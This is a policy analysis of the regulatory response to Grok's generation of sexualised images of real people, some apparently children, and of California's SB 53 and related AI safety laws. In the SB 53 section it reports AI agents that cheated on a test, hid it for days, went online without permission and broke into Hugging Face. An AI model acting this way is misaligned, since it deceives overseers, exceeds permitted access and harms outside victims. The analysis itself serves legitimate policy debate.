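xAI develops the chatbot Grok, and X, the social network formerly called Twitter, deploys it. Both companies now belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has renamed xAI SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could give Grok an ordinary photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. Many did this to women and some to children, and the images spread on X.

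The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half depicted people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children. The analysis doesn't measure how many of the images were made without consent, since some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people.

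Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number by scaling up from a sample, so "at least" is too confident.

The table compares what the main regulators asked for and what had happened by 5 December 2026.

| Regulator | Main demands | Legal basis | First deadline | Maximum penalty | Result |
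|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | An explanation of X's safeguards, then binding requests for information | Online Safety Act, sections 9–12 and 20–22 | 9 January | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Still open; no provisional decision announced |
| European Commission | Retained documents; the risk assessment due before launch | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 42 | None announced for the assessment | 6% of worldwide turnover | Still open |
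| California's attorney general | An end to the images, and confirmation of the steps taken | State laws on intimate images, child abuse material and unfair competition | 21 January | Civil penalties for each violation | No lawsuit or settlement apparent |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Effective safeguards | National rules on online services | None once the blocks began | Continued blocking | Access restored on 23 January and 1 February |

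### Ofcom's power to demand information

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

Ofcom's first request was much like a letter of inquiry, but section 100 of the Online Safety Act also lets it require the information it needs to do its job. The week after it opened the investigation, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests, which a company must answer accurately, completely and on time.

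Ofcom fines companies for ignoring these requests, but the fines can be small. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and only £30,000 for failing to answer. A £30,000 fine would be negligible for X, but Ofcom could set a far larger one for a company of that size.

Ofcom had less power over xAI because the Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that if a chatbot only talks to one user at a time and doesn't search the internet, the Act covers it only if it can produce pornography, and then only requires age checks. Ofcom could therefore investigate how the images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. This is a serious gap because the developer probably holds most of the evidence about how the model was trained and what it was tested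 for. Britain's data protection regulator has partly filled the gap by investigating both companies and the development of Grok.

Ofcom also tested the product itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) reports that Ofcom's researchers planned to use their own accounts and devices in February and March. This was a good idea because Ofcom could compare X's answers with what Grok did.

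Nine months after it opened the case, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The fix is still the clearest example in this case of a regulator using evidence it gathered to get a company to correct a problem.

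### The Commission's order to keep documents

The European Commission started by preserving the evidence. On 8 January it extended an earlier order so that X had to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. A spokesperson said the Commission doubted X's compliance and needed "to be able to have access to them if we request it explicitly" (GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). The order makes later demands much more useful, though it produces no evidence by itself. It expires in less than four weeks, so the Commission has good reason to extend it again.

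The Commission opened its formal case on 26 January. Under the Digital Services Act, a company may decline a simple request for information, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the Commission requests the information by formal decision, the company must answer or face fines. The Commission can also conduct interviews and inspections, and it said it might impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments", according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*.

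These powers are strong but slow to use. The Commission took about two years to fine X €120 million in an earlier case, partly over its misleading blue checkmarks (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). It opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024, and this week it reached only preliminary findings (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). At that pace, the Grok case could easily last into 2028.

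### Why a missing risk assessment is a breach

Ofcom and the Commission's best question was whether X had assessed the risks before it let users edit images with Grok. British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. European law similarly requires very large platforms to assess a new function before launching it if it is likely to have a critical impact on their risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok and sent it the report (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

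This question is hard for a company to escape:

- If X has no assessment, it has broken the law, whether or not anyone can prove that the images caused harm.
- If X has one that overlooked sexual images of real people, the regulator can argue that it was inadequate, because the danger was obvious.
- If X foresaw the images and launched anyway, the regulator can ask which safeguards it considered and why it thought they were enough.

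Casar and his colleagues had no such rule to rely on when they asked OpenAI and Anthropic to count their models' unauthorised actions. A duty to assess gives companies less reason to avoid looking for problems, because failing to look is a breach of these laws. X can be fined for a missing assessment, whereas xAI lost little except goodwill when it was late with its voluntary safety framework.

There is some evidence that X never assessed Grok's risks. A senior Commission official told reporters there were grounds to believe X had not done so when it introduced Grok's functions in Europe (Jones, 2026, *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*). Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one report, X considered child sexual abuse material, but rated its spread a "low risk item" and concluded that the company's controls were managing it.

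The annual reports don't settle the question, because X could have written a separate assessment that the public hasn't seen. X could also argue that Grok is xAI's product and not part of X's service, or that image editing was not a big enough change to need a new assessment. Vergnolle rejects the first argument because she concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that the law also covers. She's probably right, since users could summon Grok in a public post and its answer appeared on X. The second argument is even weaker, because letting anyone alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result is a major change to a social network.

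A duty to write an assessment doesn't guarantee a good one. X could have produced a few reassuring pages, and regulators would then have had to argue about their quality, which takes much longer than finding that no assessment exists.

### California's five-day deadline

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January. Two days later he sent xAI a cease and desist letter that gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the images. Unlike Ofcom, he could address the developer directly, because the state laws he cited cover creating such images as well as spreading them.

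On 17 February, almost four weeks after the deadline, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). He said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content. A cease and desist letter warns of legal action but carries no penalty of its own, and Bonta does not appear to have sued.

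Virginia and Oregon instead sued under their consumer protection laws on 23 November. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a very large sum if a court counts images or users separately. It also alleges that X's statements in January about its new restrictions were misleading, because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. X made those statements while regulators were demanding answers, so if Virginia is right, a company can't safely end an inquiry by announcing a safeguard that only partly works. Oregon similarly accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

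### The countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia announced its own block the next day. Malaysia had already sent notices demanding better safeguards but found the replies insufficient because they relied mainly on users to report bad images (Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). The objection was fair because a victim can only report an image after it has been made and seen.

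Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days, when X confirmed that it had added preventive measures, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that Indonesia waited until 1 February for "a written commitment containing concrete steps". It restored access on condition that X kept that commitment, and promised to test X's claims and suspend Grok again if it found more violations. The Philippines also blocked and then restored Grok, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval* (2026).

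These governments got a written promise within weeks, while Ofcom and the Commission still have not reached a decision after almost eleven months. But the promise may have come with little evidence. Neither government appears to have published what X told it, or any test showing that the new measures worked. Blocking a service gives a government a lot of bargaining power, but it can easily settle for promises when it could have asked for test results.

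Ofcom must ask a court to block a service, and can do so only in serious cases where the company is still breaking the law. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. He suggests letting Ofcom apply for a temporary order on reasonable suspicion if the matter is urgent. Because the courts would still be slow, he also raises the idea of letting Ofcom order a company to take interim action. That power would have suited the Grok case much better than blocking, because Ofcom could have told X to switch off image editing without affecting the rest of the site.

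### Why X restricted Grok in January

X restricted the feature twice in the first half of January. The table sets those dates beside what the regulators were doing.

| Date | Regulators | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | |
| 8 January | The Commission extends its retention order | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline expires | Image generation on X limited to paying subscribers |
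| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation | |
| 14 January | California opens its investigation | New limits on images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | California sends its cease and desist letter | |
| The following week | Ofcom sends binding information requests | |
| 26 January | The Commission opens its case | |

Public outcry doesn't seem to have been enough by itself. People were using Grok to make sexual images at Christmas, but X left the feature open to everyone until 9 January, four days after Ofcom made contact. The first restriction was a poor response to the outcry, because anyone who paid could keep using the feature. Virginia complained in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

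The blocks can't explain the first restriction either. X introduced it a day before Indonesia acted, though Rankin presents it as a response to the bans and investigations. The blocks could well have contributed to the second restriction, which came four days after the first block. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes that change to pressure from European regulators. So much happened in one week that the dates can't show whether the blocks, the regulators or both led to the second restriction.

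The wording of the second restriction is a better clue to why xAI acted. The company said it would block users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming them. If it had been worried mainly about its reputation, it would have had little reason to leave the feature on elsewhere. I think legal risk, including the risk of more blocks, explains the January restrictions better than outcry does. The outcry still mattered because it led so many regulators to act within days.

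Formal demands for information do the least to explain these restrictions, because Ofcom sent its binding requests after X had announced both. Such demands mainly help regulators find out what went wrong, and they take months. The Commission's retention order came early enough to have influenced the restrictions, but a company can keep documents without changing its product.

The restrictions were incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

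### The companies' defence and the free-speech objection

xAI, under its new name, told the Associated Press that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" for finding ways to misuse the tool, and said it had tightened its protections promptly. It also said that it acts against users who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police.

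The users who asked for these images deserve much of the blame, and some committed crimes, but the defence would be more convincing if they had needed to defeat a serious safeguard. Virginia says that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. xAI had also advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content. According to internal documents described in press reports that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. No court has ruled on the states' claims, but the companies could answer some of them by publishing the tests they ran before launch.

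Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. The American government has pressured Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly and joined Musk's challenge to the earlier €120 million fine (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

The objection is strong against blocking all of X over one feature, because millions of people discuss politics there. Ofcom itself cited the effect on free expression as a reason to block rarely. Indonesia and Malaysia took the less drastic step of blocking only Grok. But Malaysia's reasons included "indecent" and "grossly offensive" images, and a government could stretch those words to cover satire of its own leaders.

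The same free speech objection is very weak against a demand for a risk assessment, because X can show a regulator what it knew before it launched a feature without removing anyone's posts. Sexual images of real children are also illegal in the United States, so this is about the worst case for a free speech defense.

### What the public can read

Regulators have received a lot of material from X, but the public can read very little of it. In January somebody asked Ofcom for records of its first contact with X, and asked whether X had submitted its risk assessment on illegal content. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that Ofcom held the information but refused both requests. The Communications Act 2003 bars Ofcom from disclosing what it learns about a particular business through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or an exception applies. This exemption from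 disclosure is absolute, so Ofcom did not have to consider whether publication would be in the public interest.

This secrecy goes too far. There are good reasons to keep X's detailed answers private during an investigation, but they don't justify withholding a yes or no on whether the company handed over a document the law requires it to have. Journalists and MPs could also reasonably ask X to consent to disclosure.

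The European rules give the public more information because very large platforms have to publish their annual risk reports. Vergnolle, who works outside the Commission, therefore didn't need X's confidential answers to find that Grok was missing from its reports. She is right that platforms shouldn't get to choose which services to include, and the Commission could settle the issue in its decision.

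The two state lawsuits are public too, but the attorneys general relied heavily on news reports, so their complaints reveal little about what happened inside the companies. If the cases go ahead, they could uncover internal records from before the launch, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are uncovering the attacker's chat logs.

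## California's disclosure law and the laws and bills that followed

British and European regulators could fault X for a missing risk assessment because their laws required one in advance. California gave developers of frontier models a similar duty through SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

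### How a vetoed bill became SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had first proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to be able to shut them down completely, hire independent auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sought large penalties if a developer's violation led to deaths or serious damage.

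Much of the AI industry, including OpenAI, opposed SB 1047. Eight California members of Congress also intervened, an unusual move on a state bill according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to a summary by the trade group CCIA, *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), he was concerned that it was too broad and not properly based on risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a more specific criticism, that the bill might cover routine work and miss smaller models with dangerous abilities if the state could not update the bill's threshold as the technology changed.

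Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose workable rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues published its report, which urged a "trust but verify" approach but endorsed no particular bill. Three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, previously a bill about whistleblowers and public computing power, based on the report's recommendations. His office announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

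A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, while OpenAI opposed it. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

Wiener gave up a lot to get the bill signed. He dropped the shutdown requirement and the penalties tied to the harm a model causes. His July version would have protected contractors as well as employees and sent incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue. The final law protects only some employees and sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. Lawmakers also removed a plan for independent audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening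 to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener probably had little choice, since Newsom had already vetoed the stronger approach.

### What developers must publish or file

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table follows the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

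| Document | Who produces it | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Basic transparency report, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model | The public |
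| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | As above | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from models used internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | OES |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | OES, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor and other agencies |

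If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents to OES too, so a victim like Hugging Face can report one without waiting for the developer. OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's.

These rules would have made Google's delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro much harder to defend, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. Under SB 53, making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it, even if the company calls the release "experimental". The law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but a release to all of Google's free users would hardly have qualified.

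The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. A large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. It chooses the thresholds itself, but it violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. Before 2026, a company that broke a promise like this risked mainly bad publicity.

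Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This exception could protect many half-truths, perhaps including Anthropic's public estimate in August of how much its research had sped up.

### Redactions and penalties

A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not let OES demand the full version. The attorney general could seek it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would need some reason to suspect that the removed material mattered.

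Only the attorney general can sue under the law's penalty section, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the section covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no penalty under it if they don't.

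SB 53 relies far more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. It provides for no audits or inspections. Companies must describe their approach to using outside evaluators and the extent to which those evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use any.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold

According to Pho, the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. "Weights" in the table are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

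| What the law covers | What happened at Hugging Face | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results | No known injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. But a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and nothing suggests harm on that scale | No |
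| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents cheated on a test, tried for days to hide it and broke into a real company | Arguable |

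The state's answer is clearly right about the first three rows, because each requires an injury or a disaster. It is much less certain to be right about deception, which a developer must report even if nobody is hurt.

OpenAI shouldn't be able to rely on the exception for evaluations, because this one measured hacking ability and was not designed to find out whether the agents would deceive their own developer. It could argue more plausibly that hiding cheating from whoever grades a test is not the same as subverting the company's monitoring, or that one break-in with limited damage doesn't demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. Against that, hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack that OpenAI failed to notice for days. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year was reportable. Her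 view fits the law's text better than the state's answer does.

The public would not have learned anything sooner if OpenAI had been required to report. OpenAI announced its models' role a day after discovering it, while SB 53 would have given it until early August to file a report. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. A report on the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May would have been the most useful to the state, but SB 53 did not clearly require one.

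SB 1047 would probably have covered both events. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was injured, as long as the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, but Newsom has since called the veto "the right decision at the time".

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

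On 21 August, OpenAI publicly asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted the law to require stronger safeguards against models that get around internal security.

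OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This is an improvement because it would include the attack on Hugging Face and would not require an injury. But the definition is narrow, since an agent that goes online without permission or talks to other agents on an unauthorised message board might not threaten anyone's confidential information. OpenAI had missed those same signs in May.

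The emphasis on training and evaluation is also slightly misplaced, because SB 53 already covers incidents with unreleased models and requires incident reports to state whether internal use was involved. The main obstacle was the law's harm threshold.

### California's attempts to close the gap

The legislature had already passed two related bills in August, which *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies as AB 1405 and SB 813. In September, Newsom signed legislation that sets rules for AI auditors and lets the state certify independent organisations to review models for safety. Neither measure changed what companies have to report.

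On 18 September Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend further changes within two months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, compared the order with his veto of tougher rules two years earlier. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Newsom asked the agency to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent verification of companies' safety documents and certified reviewers working inside the laboratories. He also asked how to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones.

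The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. The governor's office presented them as next steps, which included independent oversight, enforceable safety standards and emergency shutdowns of dangerous models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). Newsom also planned an order that would let agencies start preparing before any bill passes (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

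Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Her office describes it in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would make these changes to SB 53:

- Developers would have to report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer.
- The deadline would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk.
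- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers.
- OES could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident.
- A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue.

The power to order disclosure may be the most useful of these for investigators. OES currently has to accept whatever a company files, but under AB 1 it could ask for the logs that OpenAI and Anthropic did not give Casar. The spending test also closes a loophole, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a dangerous model and fall below the revenue threshold.

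First reports would contain little detail under a 24-hour deadline. That is acceptable if the 24 hours start at discovery and companies can add details later, as SB 53 already allows. A short report on the first day would let the state warn other possible victims.

The bill would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The change is smaller than it sounds because the current definition covers only cases where a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Unless AB 1 changes that list, a shooting by somebody who had talked to a chatbot would still fall outside the definition.

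Wiener supports amending his law and wants it to apply to more companies. He said of Newsom's change of mind, "It's a 'Welcome to the team' situation." In *RTFB*, a close reading of AB 1, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed the bill, expecting lawmakers to fix its technical problems. The legislature cannot move the bill forward until January, so SB 53 still has the definition of an incident that Newsom signed.

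### No enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That may mean companies have complied, but the public cannot easily tell, because nobody outside the state government can check whether the confidential summaries arrived or were any good.

The most promising case might involve the model that OpenAI released in February without certain safeguards in its framework. If the framework required those safeguards, omitting them could be a violation even though no harm followed. A lawsuit would settle whether "comply with" means following the framework as written or as the company interprets it. Settling that question matters far more than a penalty of up to $1 million.

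From 1 January 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated reports on critical safety incidents. The first report may contain very little if the state still believes that the year's best-known incident was not reportable.

Even a reportable incident need not lead to an investigation. LaRoche points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a company must keep. The European Commission's order to X protected the evidence in the Grok case, but none of the state laws does this automatically. A company could therefore file an honest two-paragraph report and later routinely delete the logs.

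### How New York and Illinois differ

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three states require frontier developers to report certain incidents and the largest ones to publish a safety framework.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original differed markedly from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties, but the amendment of March 2026 brought it close to California's law, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main remaining differences are in how the state runs it:

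- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, not 15 days.
- Large developers must register with a new state office, so New York will have a list of the companies that should be filing. SB 53 creates no such list.
- The maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York has also copied California's mistake of requiring death or bodily injury before a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Its faster reporting deadline therefore doesn't apply when a loss of control kills or injures no one. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

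Illinois went further in mid-2026 by requiring covered companies to have annual independent audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three statutes appear coordinated, with Illinois adding "the audit layer". An auditor could catch the sort of gap that METR found between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. The audits' value will depend on who picks the auditor and how much the auditor can see. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for financial audits, some will look for a lenient one.

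Two policy reports from the autumn of 2026 judge this model favourably. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The Carnegie report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or OES, which gives them both expertise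 and an interest in the law's reputation.

The argument for starting with transparency is good, but the Hugging Face incident weakens the claim that SB 53 provides that transparency. Lawmakers learned about the most important incident of the law's first year from the victim, the company's voluntary report and outside reviewers. They are now rewriting SB 53, largely because of evidence the law did not require anyone to provide.

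### What the federal proposals would add

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Trump administration still opposes state regulation, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that an executive order could lead to challenges to some state laws.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the three that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* describes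 the draft's terms.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability when a model does unintended harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws survive |
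| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators need no licence; the government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it can block a model | Overrides some; Anthropic has promised to rewrite this part |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for disclosure, because evaluators inside a company can notice things that nobody outside knows to ask about, and liability lets people harmed by the company obtain its records in court. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

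Schiff's approval rule would give companies a strong reason to hand over evidence, since they could not release the model without it. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT worked similarly. But approval before release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models at the time.

Anthropic's draft is the weakest of the four. To prove an imminent catastrophe, the government would need evidence that the company probably holds. Unlicensed evaluators could also vary widely in skill and independence. Anthropic has admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough", so the final version may be better.

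Some members of Congress want to override the states more broadly. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It could therefore conflict with some of California's new bills.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from July, pointed out that nothing in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act tied its override of state laws to the federal duties it imposed. If a court had struck down the federal transparency rules, the override could have survived, and developers would not have had to follow either the federal rules or the state laws. Drafters can prevent this with a clause that voids both the override and the federal duties if a court strikes down either.

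ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that states keep full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong federal framework. This order is safer because a federal agency may need a year or more to start work, and companies should have to report to someone in the meantime.

### Costs, conflicts and paperwork

In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that a few large Democratic states are pushing costly rules that will hold back American AI and imposing them on the rest of the country. SB 53 is a poor example of such rules. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company can meet the transparency requirement with the model card it already publishes. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Brookings'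 *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as a way to gather evidence without halting the technology's development.

The objection is stronger against AB 1. Resident evaluators and assessments before internal use would take up staff time and could delay research, and a wrong emergency order could be expensive. Supporters can reply that the incidents of 2026 also did harm, and that the companies left other people to bear some of it.

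Patrick McLaughlin, an economist at the Hoover Institution, worries about a "50-state tollbooth problem". In the institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), he compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where boats paid one toll after another. If each state had its own safety rules, companies would face a real burden and their disclosures would be harder to compare.

So far the states have mostly avoided this by copying one another. A developer can write one framework for all three, and can meet both California's and New York's reporting deadlines by filing within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the laws also let a state agency designate an equivalent or stricter federal standard, which a developer can then choose to follow instead of the state's. California and New York allow this only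 for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. The laws may not stay this similar, though. If California adopts AB 1 and New York doesn't change its law, the two states will have different deadlines, definitions and criteria for which companies count as large.

Some safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that SB 53 requires too little. Andrew Doris of Secure AI Project, which sponsored the law, now says it may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". A company can comply by publishing a vague framework and then following it. SB 53 may even encourage this, because a company can break the law by falling short of its framework, and a framework that promises little is easier to follow. When a developer weakens its framework, as several did in 2026, it only has to publish the new version with its reasons.

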